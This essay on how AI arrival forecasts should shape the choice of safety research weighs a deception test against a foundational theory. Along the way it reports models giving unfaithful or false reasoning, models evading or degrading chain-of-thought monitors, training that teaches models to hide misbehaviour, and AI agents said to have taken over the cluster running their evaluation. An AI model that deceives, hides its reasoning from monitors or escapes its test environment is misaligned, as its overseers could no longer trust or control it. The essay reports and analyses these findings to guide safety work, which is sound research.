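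Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that tests based on single prompts may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

### Reading what models write and compute

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they act. A monitor, often another AI, reads it alongside the record of the model's actions and can block an action or call in a person. To save money, a developer can have a cheap monitor read everything and pass only the suspicious cases to a more capable one. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

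*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring models' written reasoning because it lets people look for an intention to misbehave. It also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good example of an anytime mitigation, since developers could use it as soon as models began to reason in writing.

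The reasoning a model writes out is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for picking wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them.

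Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that a hint can influence a model's written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% may therefore understate how informative the text is, though this doesn't account for the false justifications.

A monitor can also miss more violations when it reads more of a model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or say how many records the comparison used. AISI warns that models from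 the same family may share blind spots. A plausible excuse in the reasoning might also lead a monitor to ignore an action it would otherwise have flagged. Other studies found cases where the reasoning helped monitors, so developers should test each combination of monitor and model before relying on it.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, so they don't have to rely only on what the model writes. Shah and colleagues hope this will expose models that only pretend to be aligned and show whether a written explanation matches the reasoning behind it. In April 2025 they judged this research too young for either use and said it still needed "basic science". Monitors can already use internal states for the simpler task of spotting misuse. Developers also limit what a model can access in case all these methods fail.

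### How long will the tools keep working?

Reading models' written reasoning has become a less reliable safety method within months. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at shaping their reasoning text on instruction, which it found reassuring. In September, OpenAI's new model Astra proved much better at it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

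This kind of monitoring can also miss reasoning that a model does without writing it down. AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems this way, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

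Ordinary progress in AI causes part of this decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that stronger base models and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as it builds more intelligent systems.

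One design change in Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026).

The researcher must therefore also consider whether her result will still work when transformative AI arrives. If she finishes a monitor in year two and new models defeat it in year three, it will offer no protection against transformative AI that arrives in year four. This is less of a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because a test has served its purpose once a model passes the threshold and the developer has been warned.

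Companies could keep the monitoring tools useful for longer. The Russian business site Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that wrote out long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger one that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A company that chose it would pay more than its rivals, so an agreement among companies would help. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

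It is also unclear how much less reliable monitors have become, and they still catch a good deal. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors. AISI tested this control by telling models what to leave out of their reasoning, and has published no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

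Shah and colleagues plan for the next several generations of models and leave more powerful systems for later, without assuming that one set of tools will work forever. Under that plan, near-term work could be enough as long as researchers replace tools as fast as the old ones fail. The record so far is discouraging. Astra came out only six months after OpenAI's reassuring finding, and OpenAI responded by calling for new auditing methods, which researchers still have to develop.

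Christiano argues in his lectures that none of the available fixes for cheating is reliable yet. A researcher who spoke to Axios expected many current safeguards to become useless once models are smart enough to fool people. If so, near-term work would eventually not be enough. But foundational research would still take just as long to produce a theory, and developers would need the best safeguards they could get in the meantime.

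### Would companies do the work anyway?

Companies have their own reasons to make their models behave well, and they have better access to those models than any outsider. Business Standard reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are building up their own evaluation systems. If a company would have produced the researcher's deception test without her, her contribution is only how much sooner the test arrives and how much better it is.

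Suppose she spends two years on the test, and a company would have finished an equally good one six months after her. Her work then lets testing start six months sooner. That could matter a great deal if a deceptive model appears during those months, but very little otherwise.

One reply is that an independent test is worth more than the same test run by the company selling the model. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models when processing full written reasoning. AISI said publicly that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's own staff would have found it harder to say so publicly. The episode also shows how much outside testers depend on the companies for access.

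A researcher could also choose problems that companies are neglecting now but will care about later. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) reads a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying that he looks for problems AI companies don't yet see but will probably notice before they deploy transformative AI. If the research takes two years, someone who starts now may have a solution ready when the companies begin to want one.

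This objection applies less to foundational research than to near-term work, because companies do much less foundational research. DeepMind left it out of its main plan, and very few people work on ARC's line of research. But this favors foundational research only if it has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

### Could solving visible problems do harm?

Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that even successful safety work can backfire. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved, and "illegible" if it is so obscure or hard to understand that they may well allow it anyway.

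Suppose a model has one legible problem and one illegible one. Its developer knows that it will help users build biological weapons, but not that it makes serious philosophical errors when it does safety research. If researchers solve the weapons problem, the company may release the model a year earlier, leaving a year less to deal with the philosophical errors. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. His companion list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes AI systems' need for philosophical competence and the danger that economic changes after human-level AI will concentrate power.

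Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved before deploying AI. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even after someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do hold back deployment. With that change the argument still holds, but it covers fewer problems.

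Recent evidence is mixed on whether unsolved safety problems stop companies from releasing models. OpenAI announced Astra's decline in monitorability on the day it released the model, so its leaders knew about the problem and released the model anyway. But HotNews.ro describes OpenAI and Anthropic employees who fear that the companies' most advanced models may never be safe enough to release. Their fear makes sense only if unsolved problems sometimes prevent a release.

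The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's thinking. One commenter replied that without Carlsmith, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. The commenter also argued that problems are most legible, and easiest to make progress on, once researchers can demonstrate them in experiments, so avoiding them at that point would mean giving up the best opportunity to solve them.

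Dai also reports Christiano's counterargument that solving legible problems may build the knowledge people need to solve less legible ones. For example, learning to align current models might be a necessary step towards aligning much stronger ones. Dai would ask whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

A commenter sympathetic to Dai also worried that fixes for visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and gave training models on human ratings of their answers as the main example. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, it may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping. This harm could occur even if nobody deployed the model sooner, so doubts about whether companies would wait do not resolve this worry.

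The usefulness of the researcher's deception test depends largely on what a company does when a model fails it. If the company trains the model until it passes, the model may only have learned to beat the test. If the company keeps the test out of training and uses the result to decide whether to release the model, a failure would give its leaders evidence of deception they might otherwise have missed.

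## Does the arrival date matter for choosing what to research?

Wentworth (2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that a researcher mostly doesn't need to know roughly when AI will arrive before choosing what to work on. He thought that at any given time, a team could take the best current alignment idea, implement it, run some basic tests and deploy it in about 18 months. He expected this to take under six months, but allowed extra time because people underestimate how long projects take. In his experience, a competently run software project takes longer than 18 months only when the engineers run into an unsolved research problem.

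If transformative AI is less than 18 months away, researchers should put their best existing idea into practice. If it is further away, they have time to look for a better idea first. They could spend all but the last 18 months improving their understanding, then implement what they found. Wentworth therefore thinks they should do the same work this year whether they have ten years left or a hundred.

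He says a case can be made that experiments and engineering feedback are the best way to improve understanding, so the work need not be mathematical. His argument therefore doesn't automatically favour the researcher's theory of goal-directed systems over her deception test. She should ask which project would teach the field more, and that might well be a test that showed how models hide their aims.

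Wentworth uses a separate threshold for recruitment and training. A research group may have to choose between a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study and an experienced person who can contribute now but is probably near the limit of their ability. If AI is more than about five years away, he would invest heavily in beginners and in mentoring them.

Both figures depend on how long the work takes. Wentworth told a commenter that if implementation took five years, he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. When another commenter asked about automation, he agreed that faster implementation would make the threshold even shorter. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI had already doubled the speed of coding at AI companies. But part of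 the payoff lag is the time it takes to persuade a company to adopt a safeguard, which AI doesn't necessarily shorten.

Wentworth's claim is about alignment research, but the arrival date can matter for other choices even when it is further away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of supporting political candidates for junior offices. This is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates would have time to reach more influential positions.

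### Obstacles that many approaches share

A commenter called sudo objected that some alignment research, such as work on defining agency, has a large expected benefit but is unlikely to produce anything without a lot of time. The researcher's theory is close to this kind of work. Other research brings benefits in small steps. For example, better ways of confining an AI might gain a few weeks.

Wentworth said this was their real disagreement. He expects most of the foundational progress that matters to come from "convergent subproblems", obstacles that hold up many approaches. Progress on one helps every approach that was stuck on it, so he expects useful results along the way. If work on defining agency doesn't address a shared obstacle, he doubts it is on the right path.

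He explained the idea more fully in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, using the example of someone in 1940 trying to build an electronic amplifier from solid materials instead of vacuum tubes. A student who wants to become a doctor can follow known steps, but nobody in 1940 knew the steps to a solid-state amplifier. The theories of the day didn't work, and any detailed plan was likely to fail for unforeseen reasons.

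Wentworth would have started by making it quick to build prototypes, including ones made from strange materials. He would also have looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When a prototype behaved oddly, he would have worked out exactly which conditions reproduced the behavior. This work would have helped with many possible designs. It might also have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon and the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to be crucial.

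The reasoning is that an obstacle which appears under many assumptions will probably remain if some of them turn out to be wrong. Wentworth says this happened in his own research. He had planned to align AI with human values, then decided it was probably better to aim for AI that accepts correction. His agenda stayed much the same because he thought both aims required understanding how minds form abstract concepts. *The Plan* (2023) describes an early use for that understanding in building tools that reliably read an AI's internal concepts.

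Wentworth also points out that Christiano and Garrabrant came to work on similar questions about concepts within about a year of each other. This is only weak evidence of a shared obstacle, because people in a small field influence one another. The amplifier example also benefits from hindsight, since we already know that purity and surfaces mattered and can easily pick out methods that would have revealed them. Researchers who are still confused about a problem may have to try many things and see which ones fail before they can tell where the obstacle is.

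Even a correctly identified obstacle may take a long time to remove. Suppose one obstacle would take four years to remove and another twenty, and removing the second would do ten times as much good. A researcher with ten years left should choose the first, but with a hundred years left she should probably choose the second. Her choice then depends on the difference between ten years and a hundred, which Wentworth says doesn't matter, unless partial progress on the second obstacle is useful early. His work on natural abstractions has not yet shown that it is.

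sudo made a similar point, that many alignment ideas are only worth developing on certain timelines, so advising researchers to "develop better ideas" doesn't tell them which ones. Self-driving cars are a helpful comparison. An engineer who needs an impressive demonstration soon might use special road markings, detailed maps and a lot of sensors. One who wants a car that can drive anywhere would probably work on better learning systems. Both are trying to improve the technology, and the time available affects which approach makes sense.

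Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought that theorists lose their chance to influence a technology long before engineers do. The basic principles of aerodynamics, for example, were worked out decades before the Wright brothers built their early flyers. He argued that if AI was less than ten years away, most of the important theory behind it already existed, and beginning a research career that would produce nothing for five years was probably unwise. If AI was less than five years away, he suggested moving towards engineering or getting to know the people who would build it. His argument is strongest for theories meant to change how AI is designed, because a theory that helped engineers inspect a finished system could still be useful later.

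### Does an early date tell us what kind of AI to expect?

Daniel Paleka objected that researchers can infer something from the arrival date about the kind of system they will have to make safe. If AI arrives within ten years, the first dangerous models are more likely to resemble current ones than if it takes ten to thirty. Methods for reading the internals of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on a different design. Paleka thought only one line of work in Anthropic's 2022 papers on this subject had a chance of applying to other designs. It included the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

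Wentworth agreed that the type of system was highly relevant, but he thought researchers should investigate it directly. He believed that the date depends on which architecture succeeds first, rather than the reverse, so forecasters would do more useful work by asking which architecture that will be, or what properties it will have.

Adam Jermyn replied by imagining that humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips. AI would be delayed, and researchers would have more time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but nowhere near usable today. The delay would therefore change which architecture was likely to come first. Wentworth had already accepted the narrower point that the time the current architecture needs to succeed affects whether another one overtakes it.

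Jermyn's example shows that the influence can run both ways, but a researcher doesn't need to know which way it runs. A falling barometer is evidence of rain even though it doesn't cause rain. Similarly, if early arrival and familiar systems tend to go together, a forecast of early arrival is evidence that work on current models will remain relevant.

Wentworth's advice to ask about the system directly is still good, as the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues shows. They extrapolate trends such as how much of Anthropic's research its models can do and how much those models speed up its staff, so their early dates assume that the AI they forecast will descend from today's systems. That assumption is more useful than the year for working out what sort of AI to prepare for.

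However, Thane Ruthenis warned that research into which architecture will succeed first could give AI companies simple, testable suggestions for improving their models. Publishing a forecast of the arrival date is less likely to do this.

Christiano argued in 2016 for preparing for familiar systems even without a confident forecast, and *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at his argument. Christiano thought it conceivable that people would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He didn't think they would know how to align it, or that building it would necessarily teach them how. He therefore saw no reason to wait for more information about what powerful AI would look like. His argument requires only a reasonable chance that human-level AI will be built without such new ideas, and an early arrival date makes that chance higher.

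The researcher still can't assume that an early date protects her work from becoming obsolete. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor even though it is still a kind of transformer. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* also worried about what comes after the first transformative systems. If those systems help design much more capable ones, safety methods may also have to work on AI that looks quite different, even if the first systems are familiar.

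### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Nathan Helm-Burger replied in *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* that he mostly agreed with Wentworth's premises but not with his conclusion. He didn't think researchers could safely assume they were beyond either threshold. He distinguished three ways AI progress could go:

- **Slow:** AI gives too little help with AI research for progress to feed on itself. This was the situation in 2022, and he thought it pointed to about 15 years.
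- **Fast:** each generation speeds up work on the next, but developers still have to spend heavily on training it. If this began soon, he thought, AI might be about 5 years away.
- **Explosive:** a model can improve itself without a large new training run. People might then have less than a month before things got out of hand.

Helm-Burger thought current trends suggested that advanced AI would arrive in roughly 5 to 15 years. But he also gave about a 5% chance that explosive progress would begin within five years, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would begin in the five years after that, so his overall range started at zero. Because researchers might have only five years, he gave a lower expected value to mentoring and to research that requires many sequential steps.

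Helm-Burger's view of early arrival is quite different from Paleka's. He thought the explosive case would probably come from outside mainstream machine learning, perhaps from a group copying the human brain or from a lucky academic experiment. The AI could then arrive early and be unfamiliar. He advised researchers to be less confident that they had more than ten years, and that the AI they eventually had to align would resemble current models.

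His proposal was a secure, isolated environment in which researchers could test any model before its release. They could run the model as slowly as they liked, record its internal activity, erase its memory and repeat a test, or switch off parts of the network. None of this depends on a particular architecture. The environment would still be useful if AI came late, so building it early would waste little effort. By Wentworth's own standard, this looks like work on a shared obstacle, even though the engineering could start immediately.

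Helm-Burger was confident that researchers could safely study even a mildly superhuman AI in this way. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gives some reason for doubt. As Christiano describes it, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Helm-Burger had much closer control in mind, with days to examine each subjective millisecond of a model's activity, but test environments can fail. He also expected that it would take time to persuade developers to use the environment consistently.

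### The 18-month threshold in December 2026

When Wentworth wrote his post, most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Eighteen months from December 2026 is about June 2028, and many of them are no longer confident that AI won't take off by then. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, almost exactly when that period ends, and Lifland's was mid-2030.

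Safety researchers might still be able to influence how companies build AI after an Automated Coder arrives. It could replace a company's software engineers, but the company might still need people to decide which research ideas to pursue. The scenario *AI 2027* put about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But automated coding would speed up AI development, so safety researchers would effectively have less time than these dates suggest.

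Kokotajlo's median also implied a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before mid-2028. Wentworth's condition for caring about dates was a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff on the order of 18 months. A researcher who waited until the median was 18 months away would already have ignored a large chance that AI would come sooner.

The November forecasts make this more pressing. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts within about the next 13 months. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. By Wentworth's own rule, anyone who accepts these estimates should treat the date as relevant.

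Other forecasters think the threshold is still some way off. Ord's distribution from March gives transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by June 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, but his median was 2034. Erdil's forecast was later still. According to Mother Jones, the consensus among people worried about extreme risks is a few years, which falls between Wentworth's two thresholds. That would leave time to improve understanding before implementing anything, but perhaps not to train a beginner who needs five years.

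If the researcher thinks June 2028 is the most likely deadline, neither of her projects would be finished in time. Her theory would take decades, and she expects her deception test to take two years. She would have to build a smaller test from methods that already work, or help a company adopt someone else's. If she gives June 2028 only a small chance, Wentworth's original advice is still reasonable, and she should choose the project that would improve understanding most. Many researchers will be somewhere in between, and Wentworth gave no figure for a "nontrivial" probability, so his rule doesn't determine how much a 10% or 30% chance should change their plans.

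Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it depends on AI arriving after 2027, or if it has no fallback for a later date. A research field can meet both requirements more easily than one person can, because some people can prepare existing safeguards while others keep looking for better ones. Forethought adds that work aimed at early arrival builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI came later.

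Some people who expect AI very soon would put much of their effort into gaining time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or much slower development, within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside technical researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and companies' use of computing power, so that a pause can be based on evidence. He would still have some people work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers. If a pause moved the deadline beyond 18 months, Wentworth's case for improving understanding would apply again. A researcher who thinks a long pause is likely therefore has a reason to continue foundational work, even if she accepts the November forecasts.

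## How much value does a slow project lose if AI may arrive first?

The researcher can multiply each project's payoff by the chance that its result comes in time. This shows how much a given chance of early AI arrival should count against the project, which Wentworth's rule doesn't specify.

### The calculation

Suppose a project is worth *V* if people are using its result before the deadline, and nothing if they aren't. If its payoff lag is *L* years, its expected value today is

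*V* × P(deadline later than *L*)

The second factor is a survival probability, the chance that the deadline does not arrive within the next *L* years. *V* should already account for the chance that the project fails for reasons unrelated to the deadline. If a theory would be worth 100 units but has a 10% chance of working out, *V* is 10.

Now write S(*L*) for the survival probability and compare a slow project with a fast one. The slow project is the better choice if

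*V*(slow) × S(*L* slow) > *V*(fast) × S(*L* fast)

which rearranges to

*V*(slow) ÷ *V*(fast) > S(*L* fast) ÷ S(*L* slow)

The slow project breaks even with the fast one when its payoff is larger by the ratio of their chances of being in time. If the fast project has a 90% chance and the slow one has 45%, the slow one's payoff must be more than twice as large for it to be the better choice.

If AI arrives before she could finish either project, both are worthless, so those scenarios don't affect which is better. The comparison depends on what fraction of the scenarios that leave time for the fast project also leave time for the slow one. In the example, that fraction is half. A large chance of AI next year is therefore no reason to prefer a three-year project to a twelve-year one, although it is a good reason to look for a project that takes six months.

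### Two forecasts, two rankings

*Broad Timelines* mostly argues against planning around a single date. Someone who treated Ord's median of 2038 as the date AI will arrive would give full value to an eleven-year project begun in March 2026 and none to a thirteen-year one. Ord thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, because that confidence would mean thinking other experts are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. He warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it may well not erupt.

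Ord's forecast puts the chance that AI has not yet arrived at 90% after 3 years, about 80% after 5, 50% after 12 and 10% after 100. He gives no figure for 50 years, so it has to be interpolated. If the chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't already arrived, is the same every year from year 12 to year 100 (about 1.8%), the figure for year 50 is 25%. Other ways of interpolating between years 12 and 100 give figures from about 19% to 33%.

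Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord described it in March, was much earlier. Its figures by presidential term add up to 28% before January 2029, 63% before January 2033 and 76% before January 2037. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median in December 2030. Interpolating between those points gives a survival probability of about 70% at 3 years, 48% at 5 and 22% at 12. Ord read the chart as leaving 10% beyond about 25 years, so the 50-year figure is at most 10%. It may well be lower, since Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050 in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

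| Payoff lag | Chance of being in time (Ord) | Payoff needed to beat a 3-year project | Chance of being in time (Kokotajlo, March) | Payoff needed to beat a 3-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | – | 70% | – |
| 5 years | 80% | 1.1 times | 48% | 1.5 times |
| 12 years | 50% | 1.8 times | 22% | 3.2 times |
| 50 years | 25% | 3.6 times | at most 10% | at least 7 times |

The two forecasts lead to different choices when the slow project's payoff falls between the two break-even figures in its row. Suppose the deception test takes three years, a year more than the researcher hopes, and has an invented payoff of 100. Suppose also that a five-year project is worth 130, a twelve-year project 250, and the fifty-year theory 600, which are also invented figures. On Ord's forecast the expected values are 90, 104, 125 and 150, in that order, so she should choose the theory. On Kokotajlo's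 they are 70, 62, 55 and at most 60, so she should choose the test.

A theory worth only three times as much as the test would be the worse choice under both forecasts, and one worth twenty times as much would be the better choice under both, even if its chance of being ready in time were only 6%. The difference between Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts changes the theory's break-even payoff by a factor of two or three. Her guess about what a finished theory would be worth could easily be wrong by more than that.

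The table also treats the arrival of AI that matches top human experts, which is what Kokotajlo was forecasting, as the deadline for safety research, though that research might still be useful for a while afterward. Replying to comments on his essay, Ord said he prefers a vague threshold to a precise one, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, because a planner using a precise milestone must also forecast how its date relates to the date by which people must have solved alignment. If the deadline came a year after Kokotajlo's milestone, a three-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 70% to about 80%, and a five-year project's from 48% to about 58%. The choice of event matters even more for very long projects. A commenter noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. If superintelligence is the true deadline, that interval implies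 a more than 10% chance that a theory finished in 2076 would still be in time.

### How stable are the inputs?

Slow work would lose even more value under Kokotajlo's later forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues published their August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was then less than two and a half years away. Under the group's November forecast, a project that pays off at the end of 2027 would keep between 35% and 65% of its value if nobody slows development, and a two-year test started now would keep less.

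Other forecasts imply a much smaller discount for slow work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives. Half of that 80% gives a 40% chance by 2047, so a project with a twenty-year lag would keep about 60% of its value.

One person's forecast can also change a lot during a slow project. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. On that view, a twelve-year project begun in 2018 had a better than 70% chance of finishing in time. By November 2020, he thought there was a 50% chance of passing the point of no return by 2030, the year the project would have finished. His median forecast for AGI was 2027 for most of the period from late 2022 to early 2025, but by January 2026 it had moved later again, to December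 2030. Someone who recalculated each year using his latest forecast might have abandoned the project in 2023 and regretted it in 2026.

The reader who commented in August worried that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging. Lifland replied that it is hard to say how far apart two forecasts are for practical purposes. If one forecaster's median is a day away and another's is ten days away, they disagree by a factor of ten, but both should do much the same thing. He also thought a one-year gap matters more when AI is close than when it is a decade off, so counting the years between medians doesn't work either. The break-even rule partly solves this problem by treating two forecasts as different in practice only if they give different survival ratios for the projects someone could actually choose. Nobody can build a deception test in ten days, so the disagreement in Lifland's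 example wouldn't affect a researcher's choice of project.

### Ord's book

Ord applied the calculation to his own work. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wondered whether AGI was too close for a book to be worth writing. The book came out in time, and he has since met many people who say it led them to work on those threats. Afterwards he thought there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave the lack of time too much weight. A book has a five-year lag, and he estimates a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

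Ord admits there is a 1 in 5 chance that he would regret his choice, but he doesn't think people should choose whatever they would regret least. The notes to his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), list minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the mistakes he discusses.

The estimate that a book would keep 80% of its value depends on Ord's forecast. Using Kokotajlo's March figures, it would keep about 48%. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that automation is the deadline, the book would keep half its value.

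Ord also guesses that if someone's best option, leaving AI aside, would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. On his forecast, a project with a lag of 5 to 10 years keeps between 80% and about 59% of its value, so before that discount it must be 1.25 to 1.7 times as valuable as a project that pays off immediately in order to beat it. If best options really are several times better than the alternatives, they should remain best after the discount nearly every time, so "half" looks cautious. He presumably chose a low figure because he also thinks safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a separate reason to prefer work that pays off soon.

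Ord gives good examples of slow projects with very large payoffs. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he first heard of AI governance ten years ago, it was one researcher's proposal for a new field, and hundreds of people now work in it. But Ord chose these examples knowing that they had worked. Someone deciding today whether to start an organisation has to consider the average payoff, including from organisations that never grow.

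Ord lists foundational research among the slow work that deserves more attention, along with PhDs, new organisations and training students. His guess about 5 to 10 years is good support for a PhD in agent foundations, but much weaker support for a theory that takes fifty years, which has about a 1 in 4 chance of being ready in time on his forecast.

### When the simple assumptions fail

The basic calculation gives an unfinished project no value. But work on a theory usually produces partial results before it is finished, and the researcher can count each one as a small project with its own lag. Suppose the theory's total value is still 600, but 60 of it comes after five years as a sharper definition of deception and another 120 after twelve years as a method for inspecting models. On Ord's forecast, the theory's expected value rises from 150 to 213. On Kokotajlo's, it rises from at most 60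 to at most 97, and that upper limit is more than the test's 70.

So the choice may depend on whether the theory would be useful in its first decade. Wentworth expects it would be, if it addresses an obstacle that holds up many approaches. But the partial results of agent foundations have so far been useful mainly to other theorists. Early results that only help others finish the theory shorten its lag but don't count as separate payoffs.

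Delays in adoption reduce the fast project's value most. If the test takes three years to build and a company needs two more to put it into use, the total delay is five years. On Ord's forecast, the test's chance of being in time falls from 90% to 80%. On Kokotajlo's, it falls from 70% to 48%, which removes almost a third of the test's value. Two extra years would lower the fifty-year theory's chance by only about one percentage point on Ord's forecast. A researcher who expects AI soon might therefore do more good by getting a company to use an existing test than by improving the test.

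She also can't know the lags exactly, and using the average lag can make a slow project look worse than it is. A project that is equally likely to need 5 years or 19 needs 12 on average. On Ord's forecast, a project that certainly takes 12 years has a 50% chance of being in time. The uncertain one has about 62%, the average of 80% for 5 years and 44% for 19. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the figures are 22% and about 31%. Finishing early raises the chance more than finishing late lowers it, because AI is less likely to arrive in any given later year. This counts in favour of research that might have a sudden breakthrough, provided the chance of one is real.

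Results could also be useful after transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have proposed "Plan A", an international agreement to slow AI development. Under it, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, countries would pause at AI that outperforms top experts, in the mid-2030s. A twelve-year project begun in 2026 might finish during the pause and influence how people build superintelligence. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If *q* is the chance that a late result is still usable, the expected value becomes

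*V* × [S(*L*) + *q* × (1 − S(*L*))]

On Kokotajlo's March figures, a *q* between 5% and 20% raises a twelve-year project's chance of being useful from 22% to between 26% and 38%. This may count some scenarios twice, because his group only made clear in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. The fifty-year theory gains much less, since the pause would have to last about forty years unless AI systems sped up the research.

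The estimate of a theory's value may also be too high, and comparing many theories makes this worse because the researcher is likely to choose one she has overestimated. Suppose she considers ten theories. Each is really worth three times as much as the test, but her estimate of each is equally likely to be double the true value or half of it. The chance that at least one looks worth six times as much as the test is 1,023 in 1,024. She chooses that theory because six is above the break-even figure of 3.6 on Ord's forecast. Its true value is only three times the test's, so the test was the better choice.

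Her estimate for the test can be wrong in the same way, but probably by less. People have built similar tests before, and in two years she will know how well hers worked. Nobody has finished a theory like the one she has in mind, and she might not find out for decades that she overrated it. A reasonable precaution is to halve the theory's estimated payoff and check whether its expected value is still higher than the test's. In the earlier example it isn't, because a payoff of 300 gives an expected value of 75 on Ord's forecast, below the test's 90.

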